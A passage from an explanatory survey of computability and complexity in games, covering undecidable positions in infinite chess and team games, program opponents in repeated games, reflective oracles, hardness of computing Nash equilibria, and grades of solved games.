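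Biderman (2020) extended the construction so that the players make real choices before the machine starts. Suppose Alice chooses a number *x*, Bob chooses *y*, and the machine then searches for a *z* that makes a given polynomial equal zero. Alice can force a win if and only if there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, a suitable *z* exists. More rounds of choices give statements with more alternations between "there is" and "for every". A method that could tell, for any position, which player can force a win could therefore settle every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and basic logic. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not do that.

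Both constructions use 60-card decks that are legal in a tournament format, but they need unlimited time and creatures. Biderman accepts that a player who built one in a tournament would probably be penalized for deliberate delay. With a fixed limit on turns and on the numbers players can choose, the result would be computable.

### Chess on an endless board

In infinite chess, the board extends forever in every direction, and a game that never ends is a draw. Evans and Hamkins (2013), in *Transfinite Game Values in Infinite Chess*, constructed a position with infinitely many pieces in which White has a program that beats every program for Black. Black can force a draw, but only with a strategy that no program can carry out. The position itself is computable, which means a program can work out what stands on any given square.

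Black's king is in a network of narrow passages that branches like a tree. White's king follows, so Black must keep climbing. Some passages are dead ends where White gives checkmate, but at least one route goes on forever, and Black draws by following it. *Transfinite game values in infinite games* (Leonessi, 2021) describes the same contest without chess pieces. One player climbs a tree, while the other just says "OK" and wins if the climber reaches a dead end.

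The tree must have an endless route that no program can follow. To build such a tree, we again number all programs and run each one with its own number as input. If program 7 outputs "left", every route that turns left at its seventh fork eventually reaches a dead end. If it outputs "right", the same happens to routes that turn right there. The dead end may be far past the fork, because it appears only once program 7 has finished.

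Suppose program number *k* on the list could give a safe turn for every fork. When we run it on *k*, it outputs its turn at fork *k*, which is the turn that leads to a dead end. So every program for Black eventually loses. Tossing a coin at each fork also almost certainly fails eventually, because infinitely many forks have a bad side. In Rabin's game, by contrast, random choice nearly solves the problem.

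Black's difficulty disappears if the game's length is limited. To get past a million forks, Black can run each of the first million programs for a million steps and avoid the turns they output. This takes about a trillion steps in total, which an ordinary computer can run. Any dead end Black misses this way is beyond the limit.

The original position is a draw or a win for White depending on which strategies we allow. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games*, mention the view that a solution to a game is convincing only if the players can compute it. On this view, White wins. But restricting play to programs can also leave a game with no settled result. Evans and Hamkins describe another position in which every program for either side loses to some program for the other.

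*Universality of Infinite Chess* (Bolan and Tsevas, 2026) proves a much more general result. It covers games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers, any win happens after finitely many moves, and endless play is a draw. For every such game, the paper constructs an infinite-chess position with the same result under best play. A program can convert a winning or drawing strategy for one into a strategy for the other.

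In their construction, two bishops chase each other through a network of diagonals. A player names a number by moving to one of the infinitely many safe squares on a diagonal, and loses if no safe square is left. As a result, in some computable positions a player can force a win, but only with a strategy that no program could follow. In another position, a program playing White beats even opponents who can look up answers to the halting problem and to many harder problems, although Black can force a draw in principle.

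These results all use infinitely many pieces. Dan Brumleve, Hamkins and Philipp Schlicht showed that with finitely many pieces, a program can decide whether White can force mate within a given number of moves. The question can be written using only the addition and ordering of whole numbers, and a program can decide all statements of that kind. Trying every move would not work, since a rook may have infinitely many. When Poonen wrote his survey, it was still unknown whether a program can decide if White can force mate with no limit on the number of moves.

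### Teams that cannot share what they know

Hearn proved in 2006 that team games with hidden information can be undecidable even with finitely many positions, because the players can remember more and more as the game goes on, although the board holds a limited amount of information. Roughly, in the proof, two teammates must recite the steps of a computation without hearing each other, while their opponent secretly lets one of them get ahead and checks that their accounts agree. The team can keep passing this check only by carrying out the computation correctly, so whether it can win depends on what the computation does.

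A game that people play could be undecidable. In Rengo Kriegspiel, a form of Go, two teams of two take turns and each player sees only their own moves. Demaine and Hearn described it as "a game humans play that is not obviously decidable", and Auger and Teytaud conjectured in 2012 that it is undecidable. Other researchers have proved that generalised team versions of video games such as *Mario Kart* are undecidable, but Biderman objects that these proofs need custom boards that the published games do not include.

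Armies and companies also consist of people who each see only part of the situation, so Hearn's result is closer to real conflicts than infinite chess is. But the result still requires games with no limit on their length. If a conflict must end within a fixed number of turns, with a limited number of options at each turn, a program could in principle find the team's best strategy by trying every combination.

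## Playing against an opponent that is itself a program

In the games above, the rules made the best strategy impossible to compute. Even when the rules are very simple, the opponent can make the best strategy impossible to compute if the opponent is a program and the game repeats forever.

### Matching pennies between programs

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher is a program that predicts the opponent's next move from the moves so far and shows that side. If this program always finishes, an opposing program can run a copy of it and show the opposite side. The matcher then loses every round, so no program can predict every other program.

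Forecasting with probabilities doesn't help, because an opponent can show tails whenever the forecast gives heads more than a 50% chance, and heads otherwise (Nachbar 1996, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*). The forecast probability is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

If two programs try to simulate each other, neither finishes, because the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on. But a player with enough extra computing power can simulate a weaker opponent. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, considered deterministic opponents whose computing time per move grows at most as a fixed power of the number of rounds played. A program can list all such opponents. The matcher assumes that it faces the first one on the list, plays the winning reply, and moves on to the next after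 each loss. Once it reaches the actual opponent, it wins every later round. The number of losses is smaller than the opponent's position on the list, which could be enormous.

This method can't beat every program that always finishes, because no program can list all of those programs and no others. It also can't beat a player who tosses a fair coin each round, since the two players' moves match half the time whatever the matcher computes, making the average payoff 0. Tossing a coin is the guaranteed strategy from the minimax theorem, and no amount of intelligence overcomes it. However, the coin must be truly unpredictable. A program that produces "random" moves from a fixed formula and starting number is deterministic, so Fortnow and Whang's matcher would eventually beat it if the program ran within their time limit.

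Randomness can also leave the other player with no best response. One of Fortnow and Whang's examples is a very simple machine that, roughly, shows heads and tosses a coin after each round to decide whether to settle into showing heads forever. If the matcher shows heads before the machine has settled, the machine switches to moves against which the matcher averages 0. A matcher who shows tails for *k* rounds and then heads from then on can expect a long-run average of 1 − 1/2^*k*. A larger *k* always gives a higher average, but a matcher who shows tails forever loses every round.

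### Opponents that set tests

In matching pennies, the matcher can win 1 whichever side the opponent shows, so the opponent has no way to reward or punish earlier moves. The Prisoner's Dilemma is different. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and Fortnow and Whang use these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 each | Player 0, opponent 4 |
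| Player defects | Player 4, opponent 0 | 1 each |

A player can earn up to 4 if the opponent cooperates, but at most 1 if the opponent defects. An opponent program can therefore reward players who met some condition in earlier rounds by cooperating only with them, and that condition may be one that no program can always meet.

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed two opponent programs for the endlessly repeated game, where each player's score is their long-run average payoff. One has no best response, and the other has a best response that no program can play.

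Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, prove a more general result, using a method that here gives a program we can call the tester. We number all computer programs, and in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the tester sets tests 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Test *n* depends on what program *n* does when given its own number as input:

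- If it outputs 0, the player must cooperate in that round.
- If it outputs anything else, the player must defect.
- If it never stops, either move passes.

The tester doesn't need the right answers in advance, because after each round it runs the programs from past tests for a few more steps. If one stops, the tester checks the player's move in that test. It cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, and then defects forever.

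A player who passes every test can defect in all the other rounds and earn 4 in each. The tests become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average, which is 4. No strategy can average more, so this one is a best response. A player who fails a test has a long-run average of at most 1.

Suppose some program, the player, passed every test. We could then write another program, number *k*, that takes a number *n*, simulates the game between the player and the tester up to test *n*, and outputs 1 if the player cooperates in that test and 0 if it defects. If the player cooperates in test *k*, program *k* outputs 1 when given its own number, so the right move was to defect. If the player defects, program *k* outputs 0, so the right move was to cooperate. The player fails test *k* either way, so no program can pass every test.

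In logic, two sets that don't overlap are "recursively inseparable" if no program that always finishes can answer yes for every member of one and no for every member of the other. Here the sets are the programs that output 0 when given their own number and the programs that output something else.

Fortnow and Whang's tester runs quickly and gives players who fail a chance to recover. In each test, the player must avoid the move that a particular program would make in the same position. The tests draw on a list of all programs, so any program that plays the game is repeatedly tested against itself and fails by making the move it should avoid. Each failure leads to a punishment that lasts about as long as all the earlier rounds together. Even if the player earned 4 in every earlier round, earning 1 per round during the punishment lowers its average to about (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 by the end. Because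 these punishments keep recurring, no program can secure a long-run average above 2.5, although a non-computable strategy earns 4.

These results are less severe for a player who cares more about the near future than for one who cares only about the long-run average. Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some programs still have no computable best response when later rounds count for less, in a large class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a program can get as close to the best possible payoff as we like. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the rounds after the first 1,000 carry less than a twenty-thousandth of the total weight. A player with a copy of a deterministic opponent could in principle try every sequence of 1,000 moves and pick the best. There are 2^1000 such sequences, which is far too many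 to try in practice.

### Which games allow such opponents

Dargaj and Simonsen found a simple condition for when this problem can occur under long-run average payoffs. It uses the player's minmax payoff, which is what the player gets in a single round by making the best reply to the opponent's most limiting move. If the player has at least two moves, some deterministic program has a best response but no computable one exactly when the highest payoff in the player's single-round table is above the minmax payoff.

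In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent limits the player most by defecting. The player's best reply then earns 1, so the minmax payoff is 1. The highest payoff is 4, so the condition holds.

In rock-paper-scissors, the player can win 1 against any known move, so the minmax payoff and the highest payoff are both 1. The condition fails, and it is easy to see why the player always has a computable best response. In each round, the player runs the opponent's program to find its next move, and then plays the move that beats it. (The minmax payoff here is higher than the game's value of 0, because the player sees a definite move before replying. An opponent who randomises would prevent this.)

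Dargaj and Simonsen also asked whether the two strategies in such a case could form a Nash equilibrium, with each a best response to the other. This requires that the player can earn more than the minmax payoff in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Among other standard games, the Stag Hunt meets this condition but Deadlock does not. In the Stag Hunt, both players do well by hunting together, but each can also hunt alone for less. In Deadlock, both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

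| Game | Minmax payoff | Can a program lack a computable best response? | Can this happen in an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock | 2 | Yes | No |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | No | No |

In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the player can never earn more than the minmax payoff, because the opponent could then do better by always choosing the move that limits the player most. An opponent who only cares about winning such a game therefore has no good reason to set tests like these, since any reward to the player is its own loss. The results matter more where both sides can gain, as in trade or diplomacy, but even there they depend on tests that continue forever.

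### Players who learn about each other

A player who doesn't have a copy of the opponent's program must learn from its moves. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities after every round, and plays a best response to the current beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

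It is hard to find a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the set, because each player's strategy depends on what that player believes about the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example that Kalai and Lehrer gave for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round, or forever, but switches to permanent defection if anyone defects earlier. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in a certain round may do best to start one round earlier, which is also a strategy in the set.

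But that set leaves out most of the strategies an opponent might use. The set of all strategies is too large for a player to give each one a positive probability.

Nachbar showed why it is difficult to find something in between. Suppose the players of matching pennies consider only strategies up to some level of complexity, and one player's best response is a deterministic strategy in this set. The set should then also contain the strategy that beats it every round, which is just as simple because it makes the same calculations and then shows whichever side wins. If the player could learn to predict this opponent, a strategy that loses every round would not be a best response. So either the set contains strategies the player can't learn to predict, or the player's best response is too complex to be in the set.

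Tossing a coin avoids heavy losses but doesn't solve the problem. A coin toss is a best response only if heads and tails are equally good, and then always choosing heads is a best response too. Nachbar claimed only that cautious beliefs aren't enough to ensure that learning succeeds, not that learning must fail.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a related result by adding a tiny random amount to each payoff. In matching pennies, one side of the coin is then almost certain to be at least slightly better than the other, given a player's beliefs, so neither player randomises. But two deterministic players can't both predict each other and play best responses, because each would then win every round, and only one player can win a round.

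### Reflective oracles

The same difficulty affects AIXI, the idealised agent that does best on average over all environments a program could simulate. AIXI itself is not computable, so if two AIXIs played each other, neither would include the other among the possibilities it considers, and both would lack a grain of truth.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proposed a solution based on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Players can ask it whether a program's probability of making a given move is above or below some number, even if that program also uses the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly, except that it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number. If a program might never stop, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities.

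Random answers allow the oracle to handle a program that does the opposite of any prediction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will show heads with a probability above one half, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes or no with equal probability, the program shows heads exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. A fair coin is therefore the only consistent prediction of what the program will do.

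The set of strategies that programs can play with such an oracle includes all computable strategies, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Nachbar's result doesn't apply here because it assumes that any set with a randomised strategy also contains a similar deterministic one. The oracle's set doesn't, because one of its strategies uses the oracle in round *t* to do the opposite of what program *t* would do, so every deterministic strategy in the set disagrees with it in some round. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until heads and tails are exactly equally good.

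Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein studied players who don't know the game. A purely Bayesian player may never learn enough about it, because trying something new can seem too dangerous. They therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a possibility at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. These players come as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium may not be a good outcome for them. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that two of them may end up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since this is also an equilibrium.

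Wyeth and colleagues added a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which Bayesian players know the game and repeat it forever. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing approximately as if they were tossing fair coins, without being told to randomise.

All these strategies can be "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approaches the right answer. For the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, the guesser could start with "runs forever" and change its guess if the given program stops. The final guess is always right, but in general nobody can tell whether a guess is final. A player who has to move by a deadline may therefore be using a bad approximation without knowing it.

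The proofs also require all players to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they can give different answers where the rules that define an oracle allow more than one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of the same culture. The theorem doesn't guarantee that rivals with different oracles will learn to predict each other.

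## Checking whether an optimal strategy can be found in feasible time

A program could in principle solve almost any game that people play, but the calculation might take longer than anyone can wait. How quickly the computing time grows depends on the kind of game and on the program's input. For two players with 1,000 moves each, the input can be a table with a million cells. For chess, it is a single position, which fits on a line of text but can lead to more games than any computer could store.

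| Input and task | Difficulty | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff table, two players, zero-sum: find a guaranteed strategy | Feasible | The task is a linear program |
| Game tree with hidden information, two players, zero-sum: find a guaranteed strategy | Feasible in the size of the tree | The task is a linear program over sequences of moves, if players forget nothing |
| Hex or Othello position, *n* by *n* board: find who can force a win | PSPACE-complete | Games are short but have exponentially many continuations |
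| Chess, checkers or Go (Japanese rules) position, *n* by *n* board, no limit on moves: find who can force a win | EXPTIME-complete | A forced win can take exponentially many moves |
| Payoff table, two players, any payoffs: find a Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Equilibria can encode the far end of a very long path |
| Payoff table, three or more players: find an exact Nash equilibrium | FIXP-complete | The probabilities may be irrational |
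| Payoff table, any payoffs: find the best Nash equilibrium | NP-hard | Equilibria can encode solutions to logic problems |
| Payoff table, any payoffs: find a correlated equilibrium | Feasible | The task is a linear program over combinations of moves |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a feasible method for solving it would give one for every other problem in the class. A problem is NP-hard if a feasible method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

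### Zero-sum games as linear programs

Suppose we change rock-paper-scissors so that a win with rock scores 2 and costs the loser 2. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities with which a player chooses rock, paper and scissors, and let *v* be the average that the player can guarantee. The guaranteed strategy is the solution to this problem:

Make *v* as large as possible, subject to

- *p* − 2*s* ≥ *v* (if the opponent plays rock)
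- *s* − *r* ≥ *v* (if the opponent plays paper)
- 2*r* − *p* ≥ *v* (if the opponent plays scissors)
- *r* + *p* + *s* = 1, with none of the three negative.

The optimal strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0. Raising the reward for winning with rock makes it optimal to play rock less often, because paper becomes more useful.

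Three conditions are enough because an opponent who mixes moves produces an average of the three results, which can't be worse for the player than the worst of them. Each condition adds multiples of the unknowns and never multiplies two unknowns together. Problems of this form are called linear programs, and Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that they can be solved in feasible time. A game with 1,000 moves on each side has about 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 conditions, which an ordinary computer can handle.

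In games with hidden information, the number of strategies can grow too quickly to give each one its own unknown in a linear program. A player who receives one of 13 cards and then either bets or checks has 2^13 = 8,192 deterministic strategies, and each extra card doubles the number. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided this problem with the sequence form, which uses one unknown for each sequence of a player's own moves. This example needs 26 unknowns, such as the weight on "bet with a king". If the player may later have to call or fold, the weights on "bet with a king, then call" and "bet with a king, then fold" must add up to the weight on "bet with a king". For any fixed play by the opponent, the average payoff is a sum of multiples of these weights, so linear programming can still be used.

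The method requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Koller and Megiddo proved that finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard without it. A bridge partnership, treated as a single player, lacks perfect recall because each partner chooses without knowing the other's cards.

### Board games

The sequence form doesn't help with chess, because the game tree is far too large to write down. Theorists therefore study how the computation needed grows with *n* when the input is one position on an *n* by *n* board.

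In Hex every move fills a cell, so a game lasts at most *n*² moves. A program can explore the continuations one at a time and store only the current one, which takes little memory but may take a very long time. Hex is therefore in PSPACE, and so is Othello for the same reason. Both are PSPACE-complete, but nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems are infeasible.

Without a move limit, a forced win in chess may take exponentially long because pieces can move back and forth. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) credits Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein with proving in 1981 that chess on boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson with proving the same for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984. P and EXPTIME have been proved to differ, so no method can solve these enlarged games in feasible time.

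The reason is a version of the halting problem with a time limit. Suppose a predictor could always determine, in far fewer than 2^*n* steps, whether a program of length *n* stops within 2^*n* steps. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own text and does the opposite of what it predicts.

We turn the problem into a game by writing out the computation as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. A cell's contents after a step depend only on what it and its two neighbours held before. Player A claims that a cell in the last row shows that the program has stopped, and supports this by stating what those three cells held in the row before. Player B challenges one of the three statements, A supports it in the same way, and so on back to the first row, where the players can check the statement against the input. If A's original claim is false,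 at least one of the three statements is false in every round, so B can always challenge a false one. A can therefore force a win exactly when the program stops in time. A position in this game is one short claim, but the game can last 2^*n* rounds.

Leonid Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), use a "Halting Game" to show that even a game on a single row of squares, with fighting at only one border, can take exponential time to solve. The corresponding proof for ordinary chess pieces starts from a logic game and, according to *Regular Boardgames* (2017), uses only queens, rooks, bishops, pawns and the two kings. In the proof's chess positions, White either wins or has to accept a draw by repetition.

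If a rule against endless play forces a draw after a certain number of moves without progress, and that number grows as a fixed power of *n*, chess and checkers are only PSPACE-complete. The chess that people play has a rule like this, so the unconditional result applies to a version of chess without one.

If no position may repeat, chess and checkers become EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Bläser and Czerner (2026) explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that this rule shortens games but makes them harder to analyse, because the player has to keep track of every earlier position.

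Robson's EXPTIME result for Go assumes Japanese rules, which forbid only the immediate retaking of a single stone and so allow longer cycles. Chinese rules forbid all repetition, and the computational complexity of that version has been an open problem since 1984. Bläser and Czerner proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete if the input also includes a small circuit that recognises which positions have already occurred, but they left open the case where no history is given.

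### Following a path to an equilibrium

When the players' interests are not directly opposed, each player's mix of moves has to be a best response to the other's. In a two-player game, a program can find the probabilities by linear programming if it is given the set of moves each player uses. But a player with *n* moves can use any of 2^*n* − 1 different sets of them.

Nash's existence proof suggests another method. If two players have the same three moves and payoffs, and both use the same mix of moves, the possible mixes form a triangle. Nash's adjustment rule shifts probability towards moves that do better, so it maps each point in the triangle to a point in the triangle. An equilibrium is a point that the rule doesn't move.

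We divide the triangle into many small triangles and mark each corner with the number of a move that has positive probability there and whose probability the rule doesn't raise. If a small triangle has all three marks, the rule doesn't noticeably raise any probability near it. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the rule can't noticeably lower any either, so the small triangle is close to a point that the rule leaves unchanged.

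To find such a triangle, we treat the small triangles as rooms and each side whose ends are marked 1 and 2 as a door. A room with all three marks has exactly one door, and every other room has two or none. We arrange the outer edge to have a single door, enter there, and leave each room by its other door. The walk never returns to a room, because that would require a third door, so it must end in a room with all three marks. When the game has more moves, the number of rooms grows exponentially, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

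PPAD is the class of search problems where the task is to find another end of a path, given a point where a path starts and two short programs that compute the previous and next points on a path, if they exist. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a feasible method that finds one in every case.

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD largely to describe the difficulty of finding equilibria. More than a decade later, he, Constantinos Daskalakis and Paul Goldberg proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to within a very small error is PPAD-complete for four players, as Tim Roughgarden recounts in his lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Others soon proved the same for three players, and in 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), which they wrote with Shang-Hua Teng, showed that the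 two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even if the permitted error is as large as one divided by a fixed power of the number of moves.

These proofs construct games whose equilibria carry out a computation. For example, suppose X and Y each play 0 or 1, and W chooses left or right. W earns 1 for choosing left if X plays 1, and 1 for choosing right if Y plays 1. Y earns 1 for playing 1 when W chooses left, or for playing 0 when W chooses right. If Y played 1 less often than X, W would always choose left, and Y's best response would be to always play 1. If Y played 1 more often than X, W would always choose right, and Y's best response would be to always play 0. Neither case is an equilibrium, so in equilibrium Y plays 1 exactly as often as X, which copies X's probability of playing 1 to Y. Similar groups of players can add and compare numbers, and together they can run the programs that define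 a path.

Finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete in the usual sense, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Scott Aaronson makes this point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be impossible to write as fractions. In a three-player poker game that Nash analysed, they involve the square root of 321. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for problems about the fixed points of functions built from basic arithmetic, and proved that finding an exact equilibrium for three players is FIXP-complete. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) proves the same for a problem about auctions.

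### Settling for an approximation

Suppose we scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and accept any strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. One method for two-player games guarantees an ε of one half. Player 1 picks any move, *a*. Player 2 finds a best reply to it, *b*, and player 1 finds a best reply to that, *c*. Player 1 then tosses a coin to choose between *a* and *c*, while player 2 plays *b*. Each player makes a best reply half the time and falls short of the best payoff by at most 1 the other half.

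Better methods lowered the guaranteed maximum error for two players to 0.3393 and, fifteen years later, to about one third. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reached about 0.3095, using OpenAI's Codex to propose candidate algorithms and develop the proof. This error is still large, since a player might gain almost a third of the range of payoffs by switching strategies.

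Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method in 2003 that works for any fixed error. If we draw enough moves at random from an equilibrium mix and use the sample in place of the mix, every reply earns nearly what it did before. For *n* moves and an error of ε, the sample size only needs to grow in proportion to (log *n*)/ε², so a program can try every sample of that size. This takes roughly *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε² steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but more slowly than exponentially. The method is still too slow for many real problems. With 1,000 moves and an error of 0.1, a sample would contain at least several hundred moves, and the possible samples would far outnumber the atoms in the universe.

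This running time may be close to the best possible. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that if the path problem behind PPAD takes nearly exponential time, then every method of finding an approximate equilibrium with some small fixed error needs about *n* to the power log *n* steps. Golowich used GPT-5.6 Sol to obtain a similar result for errors that shrink as the game grows, in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026). That result also assumes a conjecture known as PCP for PPAD, which says that finding an approximate equilibrium remains hard even if a small share of the players may ignore their best responses.

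Approximate equilibria can be harder to find in games with more players. An error of 1 would allow any strategies at all. Under the same assumption that Rubinstein made, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that for any fixed error below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players at which no feasible method can guarantee that error.

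### The best equilibrium, and an easier kind

A game may have many equilibria, and an adviser would want to recommend a good one. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for two players. The proofs use games that always have a poor equilibrium but have a good one only if some logical formula can be made true. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that deciding whether any equilibrium uses a particular move is also NP-hard.

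Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, introduced in 1974, is easier to compute. A trusted device picks a combination of moves at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing. For each driver, driving on while the other stops is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and crashing is worth −10. A signal can tell both to go (probability *a*), only the first (*b*), only the second (*c*) or neither (*d*). The first driver obeys "go" if *b* − 10*a* ≥ 0, and obeys "stop" if *d* − 10*c* ≤ 0. The conditions for the second driver are the same with *b* and *c* swapped.

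All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, including one with the highest total payoff. An ordinary traffic light, with *b* and *c* both equal to one half, gives each driver an average payoff of 0.5. In a Nash equilibrium the drivers choose independently, which adds the condition *ad* = *bc*. Linear programming no longer applies because this condition multiplies unknowns together. In the only Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each drives on one time in eleven and gets an average payoff of 0.

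Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended the feasible method to many games with too many players for a full payoff table, as long as each player has a short list of moves. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) covers games where each player instead picks a point from a region with many dimensions, much as a firm might divide a budget among many projects. It shows that finding a highly accurate correlated equilibrium that is short enough to write down is as hard in these games as finding a Nash equilibrium.

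### Applying the results to actual contests

None of these theorems formally applies to an 8 by 8 chessboard, because they describe how the work grows with *n* and a single board has only one size. A program with a table of the right move in every position would play perfect chess immediately, although nobody can build such a table.

The theorems also cover arbitrary positions, which may be much harder than the ones that occur in play. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein thought the positions in their chess proof would be hard to reach in a game. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but Nash's strategy-stealing argument shows that the first player can win from an empty board of any size.

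Chen, Deng and Teng showed that small random changes to the payoffs don't make the two-player problem feasible, unless randomised programs can solve every problem in PPAD in feasible time. This suggests that hard payoff tables are not rare. However, real games tend to have more structure than randomly altered tables. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026), which studies firms that choose how much to sell in several markets, finds thresholds at which the problem goes from feasible to PPAD-hard.

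Apart from the EXPTIME and EXPSPACE results, the claims of infeasibility depend on conjectures, some of which have been challenged. Deng and colleagues mention preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude that claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to test logical formulas. They add that the claimed speed-up would not directly contradict the version of the hypothesis for PPAD. OpenAI also claims to have proved PCP for PPAD, but Anagnostides and colleagues will not rely on this proof until human experts verify it.

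PPAD-hardness doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, where the only obstacle is the size of the game. In other games, a player who can predict the others doesn't need to compute an equilibrium. With a payoff table and a good forecast of the others' choices, the player can find a best response by comparing the average payoff of each option. The hardness of computing an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that a more capable player would gain little.

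The difficulty of finding equilibria is evidence against assuming that players will reach them. Papadimitriou argued in Communications of the ACM that if the fastest computers can't find an equilibrium, we shouldn't expect a market or a group of people to reach one. In his view, Nash equilibrium has "very serious credibility problems" as the central concept of game theory. Aaronson agrees that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters for debates about free markets should also take seriously how hard they are to find.

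One reply is that people may mostly play games whose equilibria are easy to find. Roughgarden notes in the same article that players in zero-sum games can get close to equilibrium just by favouring moves that have worked well. Two players with a million strategies each might need only about 100 rounds to get close.

A condition weaker than Nash equilibrium may be enough for the players, but it isn't always easier to meet. Simple learning rules can approach one such condition, correlated equilibrium, in games with short lists of moves. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) considers players who don't randomise and requires only that nobody choose their worst possible response. In a large class of games where an equilibrium without randomising always exists, finding a combination of moves that meets this requirement is as hard as finding such an equilibrium.

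Doubts about the conjectures don't fully answer Papadimitriou either. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved a result that doesn't depend on them. They studied players who start out knowing only their own payoffs, and showed that in some games these players would have to exchange an enormous amount of information to reach even an approximate equilibrium. This is also a worst-case result, so it can't show that a particular market is out of equilibrium. But it means that an economist who predicts equilibrium in a large game should give some reason to think the players can reach it.

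## Solving or approximating a real game

We can't tell from the hardness theorems whether a particular game of a fixed size can be solved in practice, so researchers have to try. They have solved several popular games, some after years of computing, and have found strong but imperfect strategies for others that are far too large to solve.

### Three grades of solution

- An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the opening position when both sides play perfectly, but not necessarily a way to achieve it. Nash's argument about Hex is an example.
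- A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the opening position against any opponent.
- A strong solution gives the best play from every position that can arise under the rules, including positions that arise only through mistakes.

Weak and strong solutions must also run on real computers in a reasonable time. Otherwise, backward induction would count as a strong solution of chess. A strong solution can be a program that computes moves as needed instead of a stored table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) presents a program that finds the best move in any position of a small game in about 0.4 milliseconds, so storing the answers would have little benefit.

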